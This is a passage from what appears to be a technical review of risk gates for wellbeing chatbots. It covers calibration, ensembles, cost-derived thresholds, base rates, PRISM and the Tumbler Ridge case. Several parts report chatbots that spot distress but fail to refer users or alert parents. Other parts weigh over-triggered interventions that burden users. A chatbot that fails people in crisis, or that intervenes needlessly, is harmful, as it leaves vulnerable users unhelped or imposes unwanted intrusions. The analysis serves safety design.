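Park and colleagues tested GAUGE on DiaSafety, a dataset of dialogues in which the harm mostly depends on context. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful dialogue scores higher than a random safe one, so random guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of harmful dialogues found with the share of flags that are correct.

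| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GAUGE (average over the reply) | 0.670 | 0.642 |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard model) | 0.588 | 0.363 |
| HateBERT (classifier for abusive language) | 0.508 | 0.628 |
| Instruction to refuse unsafe requests | 0.504 | 0.206 |
| ToxicBERT (classifier for toxic language) | 0.337 | 0.261 |

GAUGE ranks dialogues better than the guard model, but it still puts about one pair in three in the wrong order. Its F1 is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every dialogue would probably give an F1 of about 0.63. That estimate assumes that about 46% of the test dialogues were harmful, as the results of the near-random methods suggest.

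On MinorBench, a set of requests unsuitable for children, GAUGE let through 18 of 299 and Llama Guard 3 let through 291. Park and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for harmless requests alongside this result, which matters because a detector could let through no unsuitable requests simply by flagging everything.

GAUGE's most worrying weakness for a wellbeing chatbot is that it can score empathy as risk. A reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" makes words for dark emotions more likely, although it may be what the user needs. The fixed lexicon also misses slang and emojis. GAUGE can only score a reply as the chatbot writes it, so the chatbot has to draft four replies to compare four candidate actions.

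### Ensembles and upper confidence bounds

To check the upper end of the risk range, a gate first needs to estimate that range. One way is to use an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task, for example from different random samples of the data. The fewer similar cases there are in the training data, the more the models' scores tend to differ. Liu, Chen and colleagues use an ensemble of five models to estimate the value of each action, and rely more on the lowest estimate as the predicted risk rises. Their risk predictor returns only one number, but a designer can build an ensemble for risk in the same way.

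The upper end is then an upper confidence bound, which the gate compares with the limit $\tau$:

$$\bar r(h_t, a) + \kappa\, \sigma(h_t, a) \le \tau$$

$\bar r$ is the average of the models' scores, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\kappa$ sets how cautious the gate is. Suppose five models score the offer of crisis contacts at 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09. The average is 0.06 and the standard deviation is about 0.025. With $\kappa = 2$, the margin $\kappa\sigma$ is 0.05, so the upper bound is 0.11. This exceeds the limit of 0.10, so the offer fails. For the direct question about safety, the scores are 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.05. The average is 0.04, the margin is 0.02 and the upper bound is 0.06, so the question passes.

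The true risk can exceed an ensemble's upper bound, because the margin reflects only differences between the models' scores. If all five models learned from the same labels, and the annotators overlooked indirect talk of suicide, the scores can be close together and all far too low. Running one model several times produces an even less useful spread, because it mostly reflects randomness in the output rather than gaps in the training data.

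### Calibration

Comparing a score with a limit of 0.10 makes sense only if the score is calibrated, so that about 10% of the cases scored 0.10 turn out harmful. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. An evaluator sorts $N$ labelled cases into $M$ bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of harmful cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\, \bigl|\,\text{harmful share}_m - \text{average score}_m\bigr|$$

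Larger bins count for more, since $n_m$ is the number of cases in bin $m$. Liu, Huang and colleagues use a close variant that compares the model's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label is right.

The following illustrative table covers 1,000 draft replies, chosen to include many harmful ones.

| Raw score | Replies | Harmful | Harmful share | Gap | Score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
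| 0.02 | 400 | 48 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 78 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 148 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 100 | 88 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.875 |

The ECE of the raw scores is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.13. The model ranks the replies well, since the harmful share rises with every step in the score, but it is overconfident at both ends. A gate with a limit of 0.10 would let through the 700 replies in the first two groups, 18% of which are harmful.

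Temperature scaling corrects this kind of error with a single number $T$. It divides the difference between the two logits, $z = z_u - z_s$, by $T$ before turning it into a probability:

$$p_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes scores towards 0 and 1. The last column of the table uses $T = 2$, which lowers the ECE to below 0.01. The gate then correctly blocks all four groups, since even in the safest group 12% of cases are harmful. A designer should fit $T$ on some labelled cases and measure the error on others.

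Scaling does not change the order of the replies, so the AUROC stays the same. Ranking and calibration are therefore separate properties. Choosing the least risky action requires only a good ranking, but a gate with a fixed limit also requires calibration. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave all 1,000 replies a score of 0.362, the overall share of harmful ones, would have an ECE of zero but be useless for choosing among them.

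Language models can rank chatbot replies fairly well and still be poorly calibrated. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), their ratings of mental-health replies broadly followed those of human experts but were systematically too high. A gate that converted such ratings directly into risk scores would allow too many risky replies.

Guard models have similar problems. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 datasets, and even the best had an average ECE of 14.4% for users' messages and 11.4% for replies. Several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. The error also depended on which chatbot wrote the replies, ranging from 17.1% to 36.5% for Llama Guard 3, so a gate may need recalibrating whenever the operator changes the underlying chatbot. Temperature scaling worked better for replies, and contextual calibration for users' messages. Contextual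 calibration corrects a model's general bias towards one label and needs no labelled cases.

On messages designed to get around safety rules, the guard model WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. An F1 of 92.8% allows an error rate of at most about 13%, so if both figures follow the usual definitions, overconfidence alone can't explain the ECE, and the model must often have been right with low confidence. A temperature above 1, chosen to curb its overconfidence on ordinary messages, would make its scores for these messages less well calibrated.

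### What background on the user adds: RAISE

Sometimes a risk estimate is poor because the system knows too little about the user. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the user's background matters with PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic. Each scenario pairs a question with a profile of up to ten attributes, such as age, emotional state and history of self-harm. Six language models answered with and without the profile. GPT-4o, which always saw the profile, rated the answers from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user. The average safety score rose from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it. Emotional state and mental health were among the attributes that helped most.

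A real chatbot rarely starts with a complete user profile, so Wu and colleagues built RAISE, which decides what to ask. It simulates many question orders for sample queries in advance and stores the best. During a conversation, it looks up similar queries and uses their stored orders as examples when choosing the next attribute to ask about. After each answer, a language model rates how complete the user's background is on a scale from 0 to 5, and RAISE responds to the query once the background is sufficient.

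| Model | Score without questions | Score with RAISE | Questions on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.94 | 3.83 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.64 | 3.07 | 1.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.55 | 3.22 | 3.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.15 | 4.06 | 2.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.75 | 3.91 | 2.60 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.13 | 4.55 | 4.98 |
| Average | 2.86 | 3.77 | 2.7 |

Most of the gain came from asking questions, since the average was already 3.56 with questions but no stored orders. The first question produced most of the improvement. In a test on 50 profiles, the score rose from 3.33 to 4.10 after the first attribute and to 4.23 after the second.

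These scores measure the quality of replies, not the probability of harm. One of their three parts directly scores how well a reply fits the profile, so some of the improvement comes from how the scores are defined. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings on a sample of 350 cases. But the answers to RAISE's questions came from the profiles, whereas real users may lie, refuse to answer or leave.

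### The cost of asking

Asking a question places a burden on the user as well as carrying a risk. *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (2026) accounts for this burden by training a dialogue policy to maximise the task reward minus penalties for intervening and for risk under uncertainty. Wu and colleagues assume that asking about any attribute is equally burdensome, and list this as a limitation. Asking a stranger about past self-harm is more intrusive than asking for an age range.

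Suppose a user has sent one ambiguous message, and the coping exercise has a risk of 0.08. In 80% of such cases, a question would reveal ordinary tiredness, and the risk of the exercise would fall to 0.02. In the other 20%, it would reveal thoughts of suicide, and the risk would rise to 0.32. The average is still 0.08, but the chatbot can now suggest the exercise to the first group and offer crisis contacts to the second, at a risk of, say, 0.07. The total risk is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.03, plus any harm from the question itself. If the question drives away 1% of users in distress, the total is 0.04, half the risk of suggesting the exercise straight away. Asking reduces the total risk as long as the question harms fewer than 5% of users. It does not reduce the risk if the answer would not change what the chatbot does next.

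### Where the labels come from

Few operators learn what happens to users after a conversation, so most labels come from people who read transcripts and judge whether a reply could do harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales after training together for 90 minutes. Their ratings of the likelihood of harm had an intraclass correlation of 0.161, meaning that about 16% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between replies. Averaging the three ratings raised the correlation only to 0.366. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations or thoughts of suicide.

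The intraclass correlation makes the disagreement look larger than it was on the rating scale. For replies about suicidal thoughts, ratings differed from the three raters' mean by about 0.6 points on average. The correlation is also low when the replies differ little from one another, and one psychiatrist's ratings for the likelihood of harm averaged 4.78 out of 5, which left little room for differences between replies.

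Much of the disagreement was systematic. When one psychiatrist gave a reply 4 for how clearly it stated the chatbot's limits, another gave it 2 in 96% of cases. In interviews, the first accepted replies that recommended professional help, while the second wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, so an average score of 3 represents neither view.

Clinicians can agree much more closely when they judge specific behaviour. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each, on a 30-item form that covers points such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.77, and a language model using the same form reached 0.81 against their consensus.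 The three psychiatrists' alpha for likelihood of harm was −0.014. The form is not the only possible reason for the gap, since the raters who used it all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the form, and received feedback after every 30 conversations.

High agreement on such a form shows that clinicians can tell whether a chatbot followed good practice, but it does not show that users fared better when it did. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance, even though clinicians usually know far more about a patient than a transcript contains.

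A risk score depends on how strictly its training data was labelled. If a strict clinician labels 20% of a certain kind of reply as harmful and a lenient one labels 5%, a model perfectly calibrated to the strict labels will block these replies at a limit of 0.10, while one perfectly calibrated to the lenient labels will allow them. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve such disagreement over averaging it away. A designer could train a separate risk model on each of three clinicians' labels and treat the models as an ensemble. If they scored the coping exercise at 0.05, 0.08 and 0.17, the average of 0.10 would just pass, but an upper bound would block the exercise because one clinician's standard puts the risk well above the limit.

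## Deriving the threshold from benefits and harms

The limit of 0.10 in the wellbeing example was arbitrary. A designer can instead calculate a limit after deciding how much good an intervention does when it goes well, how much harm it does when it goes badly, and what happens to the user if the chatbot does nothing. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the principle for classifiers, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, given the probability of each possible class. This can mean acting on something improbable. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent.

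### The limit for a blocking gate

Suppose an intervention brings a benefit $B$ if it goes well and a harm $H$ if it goes badly, and it goes badly with probability $r$. Its expected value is $(1-r)B - rH$. Let $V$ be the expected value of the null action on the same scale. The gate should allow the intervention if it is worth at least as much as doing nothing, and solving for $r$ gives the limit:

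$$r \le \frac{B - V}{B + H}$$

With $B = 1$, $H = 9$ and $V = 0$, the limit is 0.10. Setting $V = 0$ assumes that a user is no worse off when the chatbot does nothing. If doing nothing leaves the user one unit worse off on average, $V$ is −1 and the limit rises to 0.20. A coping exercise with a risk of 0.15 is then allowed, although the 0.10 limit would have blocked it. Its expected value is 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50, which is better than the −1 expected from doing nothing.

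In the earlier example, listening had a risk of 0.12. Suppose listening has a benefit of 0 when it goes well and the same harm of 9 when it goes badly, and each other action has a benefit of 1.

| Action | Risk score | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Listen (null action) | 0.12 | −1.08 |
| Ask directly about safety | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Suggest a coping exercise | 0.15 | −0.50 |
| Offer crisis contacts | 0.06 | 0.40 |

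With $V = -1.08$ the limit is about 0.21, so all three interventions pass. If the chatbot chose by the usefulness scores in the earlier table, it would suggest the exercise, which is better than listening but much worse than asking directly about safety. So comparing each candidate only with the null action is not enough when a better alternative is available. If the designer replaces $V$ with the value of the direct question, 0.60, the limit for the exercise drops to 0.04 and the gate blocks it.

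Using a single limit for all actions also treats them as equally beneficial. If doing nothing is harmless, a sleep tip with a benefit of only 0.2 units when it goes well, and the same possible harm of 9, should have a limit of about 0.02.

### The threshold for a triggering gate

A triggering gate starts from the probability $p$ that the user needs help. Here $B$ is the benefit of reaching someone in need, and $H$ is the harm of a needless intervention. If doing nothing counts as zero, intervening is worth $pB - (1-p)H$, and the gate should act when this is positive:

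$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

The formula counts what the intervention adds compared with doing nothing. A designer can easily count the benefit twice by adding $B$ for each person helped and also subtracting $B$ for each person missed. With $B = 19$ and $H = 10$, the correct threshold is 10/29, or 0.34. Double counting lowers it to 10/48, or 0.21.

Elkan recommends measuring every outcome as a benefit or loss from one fixed baseline, and uses a published dataset on bank loans to show the errors that otherwise result. The dataset's cost table assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The table counts a missed profit as a loss but doesn't count an earned profit as a gain. This error doesn't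 change the decision, since either way the bank should lend when repayment is at least 5/6 likely, but it does make the totals wrong. The bank loses 4 with one customer in each of the four cells and gains 4 with four loans that are all repaid, a difference of 8, whereas the table gives a difference of 6.

The benefits and harms can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card-payment example, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. Approving it loses the whole amount if it was fraudulent and earns 2% if it was legitimate. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment when the probability of fraud reaches 34%, and a $1,000 payment when it reaches 3.8%. The stakes vary between conversations too, since a needless message to a parent may harm a teenager far more than a needless helpline number harms an adult.

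### When few users need help

Like Luo's judge of chatbot replies, a triggering gate raises mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot talks once with each of 10,000 users, 50 of whom need help. Its detector finds 90% of those 50 and raises a false alarm for 2% of the others. That gives 45 true alarms and 199 false ones, so only about 18% of the alarms are correct.

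Whether the gate is worth having depends on the intervention it triggers. Suppose reaching someone in need does 19 units of good. A soft check-in, like the one in Kim's journaling app, does 1 unit of harm when the user didn't need it. A forced handover, which ends the chat and transfers the user to a stranger, does 10 units of harm in the same situation.

| | Soft check-in | Forced handover |
|---|---|---|
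| Benefit to the 45 users in need | 855 | 855 |
| Harm to the 199 other users | 199 | 1,990 |
| Total | +656 | −1,135 |
| Threshold $H/(H+B)$ | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The result follows from the thresholds, because the average probability of need among the flagged users is 0.18, which is high enough for a check-in but not for a handover. The table omits the five users the detector missed because their outcomes are the same as they would have been without a gate. Evaluators often divide such a total by $B$ and by the number of conversations to get net benefit, a measure for comparing gates.

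A stricter cut-off can make the handover do more good than harm. If it found 60% of the users in need and raised false alarms for only 0.2% of the others, it would produce 30 true alarms and about 20 false ones, for a gain of about 370 units. But if a handover and a check-in were both worth 19 units to someone in need, the check-in would still be the better choice because it does less harm when the user does not need help. If a handover is instead worth 49 units, it adds 30 units of benefit over a check-in when the user needs help and 9 units of harm when the user does not, so it is the better choice when the probability of need is above 9/39, or 0.23. The designer would then use no intervention below 0.05, a check-in from 0.05 to 0.23, and a handover above that. Kim set the levels of the journaling app's ladder by judgement, and a calculation like this would at least have shown which harms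 those levels imply.

Developers already use wider triggers for milder actions. In a post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic describes a classifier that shows a banner with helplines when a conversation on Claude.ai may involve suicidal thoughts. The banner also appears when a conversation contains fiction about suicide, but a novelist can ignore it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature with much higher stakes, which notifies a friend or relative that the user may have talked about self-harm. Only adults can use it, and they must nominate the contact in advance. When the automated system flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case before any notification is sent. The notification does not include the conversation.

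In the invented example, human review would turn the forced handover's loss of 1,135 units into a gain of 660 if reviewers confirmed 40 of the 45 true alarms and only 10 of the 199 false ones. That figure excludes the reviewers' time, the delay, and the loss of privacy for the 199 people whose conversations a stranger reads because of a false alarm. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, which may be too long for someone in immediate danger.

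The calculation also assumes that an alarm leads to an action. If half of all alarms lead to nothing, the check-in gains 328 units instead of 656, even though the detector is as good as before. This seems to happen in practice. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research finding that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of a similar failure with a more drastic action, alerting parents. A lower threshold would not fix either failure if the system had already recognised the danger.

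### How rare need is

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They are estimates from ChatGPT's ordinary traffic, and the categories overlap.

| Possible sign of | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

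For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The 0.15% figure is still in use. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) applied it to an assumed 900 million users to estimate that more than 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) calls such cases uncommon but gives no new rate, and Anthropic's post on wellbeing gives none either.

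These rates are all well below the 0.5% in the invented example. At lower rates, the same detector and soft check-in produce a different outcome across 10,000 cases.

| Share in need | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 199 | 18% | +656 |
| 0.15% | 13.5 | 200 | 6% | +57 |
| 0.05% | 4.5 | 200 | 2% | −114 |

Even a mild check-in does barely more good than harm at 0.15%, the rate for users, and does more harm than good at 0.05%, the rate for messages. A gate that examines every message separately therefore needs far fewer false alarms than one that examines a user's whole week. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. A wellbeing app would have a higher rate because more of its users are struggling, so its operator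 should not use ChatGPT's figures.

The rates are also uncertain, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. They count signs in text, but some users who show signs are not in need, and some users in danger write nothing explicit. The measurement can also inflate the rate. If 0.15% of users were in need and an analyst counted the invented detector's alarms, the apparent rate would be 2.1%, about 14 times the true rate. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns of another source of inflation. If researchers have a language model name a problem in every conversation and don't let it answer that there is none, the results overstate how often things go wrong.

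The rate matters even to a designer who never calculates a total, because a risk model learns it from its training data. Developers often train detectors on sets in which half of the examples are dangerous. Elkan shows how to correct a probability $p$ that is right for a population with base rate $b$ when the model moves to a population with base rate $b'$. In terms of odds, the correction is:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

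If half the examples in a detector's training set come from people who need help, a score of 0.90 corrects to 0.043 in a population where only 0.5% do. That is below the 0.05 threshold for even a soft check-in, which would require a raw score of about 0.91. A forced handover, with a threshold of 0.34, would require 0.99. The correction assumes that only the base rate differs and that people who need help write the same way in both populations. If the training set consists mostly of blunt statements of intent and real users hint, the corrected scores will still be wrong.

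### PRISM: need, acceptance and cost

Help can be needed and still unwelcome. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a gate for assistants that offer help unprompted, for example while someone is writing code. PRISM estimates the probability that the user needs help, $p_{\text{need}}$, and the probability that the user would accept an offer, $p_{\text{accept}}$. $C_{FA}$ is the cost of an offer that the user rejects, and $C_{FN}$ is the cost of staying silent when the user needed help and would have accepted it. An offer has an expected cost of $(1-p_{\text{accept}})\,C_{FA}$, and silence has an expected cost of $p_{\text{accept}}\,p_{\text{need}}\,C_{FN}$. The gate makes the offer when that is the cheaper option:

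$$p_{\text{accept}} \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + p_{\text{need}}\,C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is weighted twice as heavily as a rejected offer, PRISM makes an offer to a user with a need of 0.9 when the estimated probability of acceptance is at least 0.36. For a user with a need of 0.1, that probability has to be at least 0.83. When the estimate falls within 0.1 of the threshold, PRISM runs a slower reasoning step before it decides. In one comparison, this step ran in about 11% of cases and raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 83.1% to 88.2%. It added about 20 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile decision time.

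The rule fits a coding assistant better than a wellbeing chatbot. Multiplying the probabilities of need and acceptance assumes that the two are independent in a given context, but people in acute distress may be especially likely to refuse help. With penalties of 1 and 2, a user who certainly needs help but has only a 30% chance of accepting it gets no offer. The rule also assigns no penalty to an offer that the user accepts without needing it, such as when a worried but healthy user agrees to a handover. A designer could raise the penalty for a miss when the danger is serious, but would still have to decide whether a rejected offer of crisis contacts does any harm.

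Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on ProactiveBench, a set of recorded computer activity from coding, writing and daily life. On its 233 test clips, PRISM reached an F1 of 86.61%, compared with 83.28% for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model it learned from, and 64.60% for GPT-4o. Three language models, including DeepSeek-R1, voted on whether each decision was right. In a check on 229 events, their verdicts matched those of human volunteers 89% of the time.

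Fu and colleagues report a "false-alarm rate" of 22.94% for PRISM, but this is the share of its interventions that were wrong. The term usually means the share of cases without need in which the system intervenes. In the invented example with 50 users in need, the first measure is 82% and the second is 2%. If accuracy has its usual meaning, PRISM's published recall, precision and accuracy match 178 correct interventions, 53 wrong ones, two misses and no correct silences. PRISM would then have intervened in 231 of the 233 clips, including every clip in which it should have stayed silent, so the second measure would be 100%. An assistant that always intervened, with proposals of the same quality, would have scored about 87%. The headline result is therefore evidence that PRISM makes better proposals, but hardly any evidence that its gate withholds interventions when it should.

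The test of the gate's threshold is more informative. In it, Fu and colleagues compared three rules on the underlying model before training it to estimate need and acceptance.

| Rule for the threshold | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 92.4% | 72.0% | 80.7% |
| Adapted to estimated need | 72.4% | 68.3% | 70.3% |
| Calculated from the costs alone | 38.5% | 59.7% | 46.8% |

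The simple fixed threshold performed much better. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration, and the formula shows how poor calibration could hurt performance. Suppose the costs are again 1 and 2, and a user whose real need is 0.9 has a 0.5 probability of accepting help. The correct threshold is 0.36, so the assistant should offer help. If the model underestimates the need as 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.63 and the assistant makes no offer. A fixed threshold avoids this error because it doesn't depend on the estimate of need.

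Fu and colleagues say that the adaptive rule overtakes the fixed one after calibration. The trained system scored higher, but training changed the model as well as the calibration, so the comparison does not isolate the rule's effect. For the trained system itself, correcting the probabilities raised F1 from 85.1% to 86.6%. In an appendix on one of the summary measures, Fu and colleagues also give a threshold that rises with need, the reverse of the rule above, and state that all reported results use it. With costs of 1 and 2, that version would require an acceptance of 0.64 for the user with a need of 0.9 and only 0.17 for the one with a need of 0.1. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the results are weak support for the derived rule.

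### Who sets the costs

In most chatbots, the operator decides how heavily to weigh each type of error, but these errors affect the operator and users differently. Every needless handover takes staff time and annoys customers, while the operator seldom learns about a user who needed help and did not get it. The operator therefore raises the threshold, then lowers it again when a missed case makes the news.

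The Tumbler Ridge case in Canada shows how much depends on the operator's choice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected and banned an 18-year-old's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not refer her to the police. According to the police, she killed eight people and injured about 25 in February 2026 before taking her own life. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that an automated system had flagged the account, but human reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning, which was the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria.

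The letter describes the decision as a balance between users' privacy and public safety, but it does not say how many more harmless users would be reported to the police under the flexible criteria. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new threshold is better. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes that the law require companies to report clear threats and that an independent body of experts decide borderline cases. It acknowledges that this duty may not settle a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not necessarily clear. The experts would therefore get the hardest cases and, like the companies, would have to decide how many needless reports are acceptable for each attack prevented.

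A designer who picks a round number for the trigger threshold because they find it distasteful to quantify harm is still quantifying it implicitly. If doing nothing counts as zero, a threshold of 0.5 implies that a needless intervention is exactly as bad as a missed chance to help, while a threshold of 0.05 implies that the missed chance is 19 times worse. Calculating this ratio from the threshold is a useful check even for people who distrust the formula, because clinicians and users can say whether they find the ratio acceptable.

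It also helps to distinguish correcting the scores from revising the judgment of benefits and harms. In a post about people in crisis, OpenAI says that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that the company was tuning the thresholds in response. Lowering a threshold catches more of the underestimated cases, but it also adds false alarms among cases the classifier scored correctly. If the scores are wrong, it is better to recalibrate them, and to change the threshold only when the judgment of benefits and harms changes.

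### Adding up harms to different people

The gain of 656 units in the invented example is the help that 45 people received minus the annoyance to 199 others. Subtracting one group's annoyance from another's help is easiest to defend when everyone faces similar risks. A user who gets a needless question today may need the same question next year, so the gate works like insurance, with a small annoyance for many people and a large benefit for a few.

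The defence fails when the false alarms repeatedly fall on the same people. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 users write horror stories or dark poetry, that two of them need help, and that the detector raises a false alarm for 20% of the other 498. About 100 of the 199 false alarms then fall on this group. Its members together lose about 65 units while all other users gain about 721, so the total is still 656. An operator who looks only at the total would miss the group's loss. Calculating a separate total for each large group would reveal it, but the operator would still have to decide how much loss to one group is acceptable.

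Others object to weighing annoyance against help at all. With these values, 20 needless check-ins outweigh helping one person, and it can seem wrong to let any number of small annoyances count against a life. Taken literally, this objection would set the threshold at zero, and the chatbot would ask every user about suicide in every conversation. People would soon dismiss the question without reading it, including those who needed it. Fu and colleagues similarly argue that assistants' false alarms erode trust. Some of the harm of a false alarm is therefore a later failure to help someone in danger, and even a person who refuses to weigh annoyance against life has to count that harm.

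An intervention is harder to justify when the people it harms cannot benefit from it. With a soft check-in, both the harm and the benefit fall on users. When a company reports a user to the police, the user bears the harm of a false alarm and strangers receive most of the benefit, so the insurance argument does not apply. Consent partly addresses this problem. Trusted Contact users choose who will be notified and can remove that person at any time, so they have accepted the risk of an embarrassing message in return for possible help. Users do not opt in to police reports, which is a reason to require stronger evidence for them, or at least a decision by someone other than the company.

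### When a fixed limit is better

The derived threshold is only as reliable as the estimates of benefit and harm, and the most serious harms are the hardest to estimate. With $B = 1$ and $V = 0$, the limit for a blocking gate is 0.10 if the harm is 9 and 0.01 if it is 99. If the experts' estimates span that range, the formula offers little guidance, and a cautious fixed limit is better because it doesn't imply precision that the estimates lack. A fixed limit is also better when the probabilities are poorly calibrated, as the comparison of thresholds in PRISM suggests.

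Weighing benefits against harms also lets the operator justify what it already wants to do. If a company counts a longer conversation as a benefit and raises $B$ from 1 to 3, the limit rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and the chatbot may take much greater risks with its users to serve the company's goals. A fixed limit does not change when someone finds a new benefit. It also suits harms that the operator has no right to trade against benefits, such as instructions for self-harm, and legal duties that apply however burdensome they are. Fu and colleagues similarly recommend adding hard safety constraints to assistants, because a gate that weighs usefulness against interruption could suppress a critical security warning.

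But a fixed limit ignores what happens if the chatbot does nothing. A limit of 0.10 blocks the exercise, which has an expected value of −0.50, and leaves the user with silence, which is worse at −1. The limit also stays the same when the stakes change during a conversation. Fu and colleagues note that their rule has this weakness, because it keeps the penalties constant although a miss becomes more harmful as a deadline approaches. A wellbeing chatbot faces the same problem when a user in distress says goodbye, because there may be no later turn in which to ask about safety.

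Designers can weigh benefits and harms but still block any intervention whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a fixed ceiling. The ceiling matters most when doing nothing is very dangerous. With $B = 1$, $H = 9$ and $V = -5$, the formula allows interventions with up to a 60% chance of harming the user. A ceiling of 0.20 would block those with a chance above 20%, but if the only alternative is silence, the user ends up worse off on average. The ceiling protects the user only if the system has a safer fallback, such as a person who can take over at once. An operator can also set a risk budget, which limits the rate of harm across all conversations, and use labelled data to choose a threshold that stays within it.

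## Combining the gate with a policy that learns

A policy is the rule a system follows to choose its next action. When the system learns its policy through reinforcement learning, as in the counselling program DeepSAGE, the reward rarely covers every harm, so the designer also has to include the risk estimate. The designer can use it to filter actions before the policy chooses one, lower the reward for risky actions, limit the average harm, or check a finished reply.

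| Design | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, then maximise | Every action taken has a risk score within the limit, unless no action passes | The scores are wrong |
| Penalise risk in the reward | Nothing about any single turn | The reward outweighs the penalty |
| Constrain average cost | Harm stays within a budget on average, if training succeeds | A few users suffer most of the harm |
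| Regenerate until a check passes | Every reply sent has passed the check, unless the attempts run out | Repeated attempts slip past an imperfect check |

To constrain average cost, the designer gives each harm a cost and trains the policy to earn as much reward as possible within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}] \le d$$

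Training often enforces this with a penalty whose weight rises while the average cost is above $d$ and falls once it is below, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weight. But a policy can meet a limit on average harm while concentrating that harm on a few users. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users and a budget of 2%. A policy that harms 40% of the 500 most vulnerable users and nobody else stays within the budget, because it harms 200 people, exactly 2% of all users.

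Training can also produce a policy that exceeds the budget. Liu, Chen and colleagues, whose insulin risk predictor scores every possible dose, also compared eight methods of this kind on two simulated robot-navigation tasks. They normalise costs by dividing them by 25, which is probably the budget. Only one method kept its cost below 25 on one task, with a negative average reward, and no method did on the other. Two of the eight methods have results that are identical to the last digit on both tasks, so the comparison may contain an error.

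### Risk-gated reinforcement learning, step by step

For both insulin dosing and navigation, Liu, Chen and colleagues combine a filter with a penalty. At each step, their controller does the following:

1. It summarises the most recent observations and actions.
2. It estimates the risk $\hat\rho(a)$ of every possible action $a$.
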